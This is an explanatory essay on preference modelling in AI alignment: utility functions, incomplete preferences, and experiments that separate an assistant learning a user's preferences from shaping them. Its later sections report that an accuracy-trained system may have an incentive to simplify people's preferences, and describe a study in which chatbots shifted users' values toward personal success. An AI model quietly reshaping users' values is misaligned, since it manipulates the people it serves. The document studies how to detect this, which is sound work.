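*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes two objections to representing what someone wants by a utility function. One is that a utility function omits the meaning of people's values. It can record that Ana prefers one doctor to another, but not that she does so because the first is honest with her. Without that reason, a system has little basis for helping her choose a new doctor.

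Systems with named dimensions, such as GUIDE, partly meet this objection, because "honesty" could be a dimension with its own weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that values are more than features of an option. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action contributes to it. Carrying a stranger's suitcase may help one traveller and alarm another. Language models seem able to make some of these judgments, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using them within a more structured model of how people decide. In that model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then chooses. GUIDE does something similar, except that its fixed weights always produce a ranking.

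The other objection is that people can't always weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

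### Two careers and a small pay rise

Philosophers use a small improvement to distinguish such a gap from indifference. Suppose Ana can become a teacher or a carpenter, both at €40,000 a year, and prefers neither. The school then offers €40,500. She prefers the new offer to the school's first one, but she still doesn't prefer teaching to carpentry.

If she had been indifferent, the two original jobs would have had the same utility:

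U(teaching) = U(carpentry)

She prefers the better-paid teaching job to the original one, so

U(teaching + €500) > U(teaching) = U(carpentry)

and she should prefer it to carpentry as well. She doesn't, so she was not indifferent, and no utility function fits all her answers.

One argument that such gaps are irrational resembles the one about the stamp collector. Ana could swap the better-paid teaching job for carpentry, since she prefers neither, and then swap carpentry for the original teaching job for the same reason. She would end up €500 a year worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that she can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down.

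A harder objection is that Ana may have a ranking she doesn't know yet. Comparing two teaching salaries is easy, but comparing teaching with carpentry is hard, so she may just be unsure. A week in each workplace might settle it. If nothing she learns ever settles it, her preferences are more likely to be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people do have incomplete preferences, but a single "I can't decide" is not enough to show that someone does.

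Standard paired comparisons can't reveal the gap because they don't let Ana say that she can't decide. Suppose she has to choose, and picks carpentry over teaching half the time, whether or not teaching comes with the extra €500. Between the two teaching jobs, she picks the better-paid one 95% of the time. If she makes each comparison equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry utilities underestimate her preference for the higher teaching salary, predicting 79% instead of 95%. They also predict that she picks the better-paid teaching job over carpentry 66% of the time, although she has no such preference.

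### Can a utility function still be good enough?

One reply is that a utility function only has to be a useful approximation for a particular decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, and a system that handles only that task can safely use a single score. Choices about films, headphones and lotteries for a few dollars also seem to fit.

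But the approximation may not hold outside the decision it came from. How much Ana will pay for a shorter flight reveals little about how she would weigh a higher salary against time with her children. An assistant that helps her for years would encounter both kinds of decision, including some like the choice between careers.

Another reply is that a system can represent the gap as uncertainty. Suppose it considers two utility functions equally likely. One gives teaching 5 and carpentry 3, and the other gives teaching 3 and carpentry 5. Each job then has an average utility of 4. But if the €500 pay rise adds 0.5 to teaching under both functions, teaching's average becomes 4.5. A system that recommends the job with the highest average would then recommend teaching to Ana solely because of the €500.

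Treating a preference as uncertain also assumes that the preference exists. Wang and colleagues keep a posterior over utility functions, and they assume that each person has a true one and that the posterior gets closer to it as the person answers more questions. The basic version of their method only accepts "A is better" or "B is better", though they say it can be adapted to allow indifference. If Ana has no ranking of the two careers, further questions can make the system more confident without making it more accurate.

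A third reply is to use the same two functions without giving them probabilities, and to say that Ana prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it higher. Both rank teaching with the pay rise above teaching without it, but they disagree about whether teaching is better than carpentry, with or without the rise. This pair of functions fits all of Ana's answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend related methods, such as a separate score for each value or a range of utilities for each option, partly because these show where the hard choices are.

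However, a set of functions doesn't determine what an agent should do when they rank options differently. If Ana can't be reached and an offer is about to expire, the agent needs another rule, even if that rule is to do nothing. With many dimensions, few options will be best under every function, so the agent may have to refer most decisions back to her. It would also have to learn the set from her answers, so it would need to let her say that she can't rank two options and work out whether she means it or just wants to finish. A set of utility functions also explains her reasons no better than a single function does.

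### Why correct predictions can't separate learning from influence

Suppose an assistant explains lug depth to Ana, asks how much grip she wants and correctly predicts that she will buy boots with deep lugs. The assistant may have helped her recognise that deep lugs suit the walks she has planned, or its questions may have led her to overestimate how much grip matters to her. The prediction is correct either way, so we can't tell from a high match rate which happened.

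*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that checking whether a system satisfies the preferences people express can't show whether it respects those preferences or shapes them. A system trained to predict accurately might even have an incentive to make people's preferences simpler. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider aiming instead for what a person would want if she were better informed. This works when she is only missing facts, but not when her values change, because neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed.

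Random assignment can at least detect influence. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to one of two assistants, one that asks mostly about grip and one that asks mostly about weight. A month later, everyone chooses between a pair of boots with better grip and a lighter pair. If the assistants only learned what people already wanted, about the same share of each group should choose grip. If 65% of one group and 40% of the other choose grip, the choice of assistant changed the decisions of at least 25% of people. Each assistant could still have predicted most of its own group's choices.

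The experiment also needs a group that neither assistant questions, because two assistants could influence people in the same direction. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found such a case. They had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. After each dilemma, participants answered a questionnaire about their own values. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. They instructed the models to help people reason without recommending anything, and their prompt named no values.

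People who talked to a model then gave personal values, especially their own success, more weight relative to social values than people who read the summary did. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, so comparing the models only with each other would have missed most of the effect. People's opinions of the model they had used did not predict how much their values shifted.

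The shift had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, for which nobody used AI. But the whole session typically took only 29 minutes, so the change of subject may have mattered more than the time. Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action the advice favoured, so the shift may not have changed anyone's recommendation. Still, a preference stated at the end of a conversation with an assistant could partly reflect a temporary change in what seems important, which is a good reason to test it again days or weeks later.

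As in the GATE study, equal group averages would not rule out influence, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out. To detect this, the researchers could also ask people to choose before the conversation, then check whether those who talked to an assistant changed their minds more often than those who didn't. But the early choice might itself create a preference, so only a random half of each group should make it.

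An effect that lasts could be useful learning or lasting influence. After the delayed choice, the researchers could give everyone the same full account of grip and weight, then let them choose again. If the groups now agree, the earlier difference probably came from what each assistant had left out. If they still disagree, there may be no single preference for the questions to uncover, and the researchers need another standard for which changes are acceptable. For political questions, *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discussed policy proposals, as the standard. It randomly assigns people to discuss the same proposals with different language models or to a control group, then compares the changes in their views with those in the polls. There is no equivalent for most personal choices, such as whether Ana should teach or become a carpenter.
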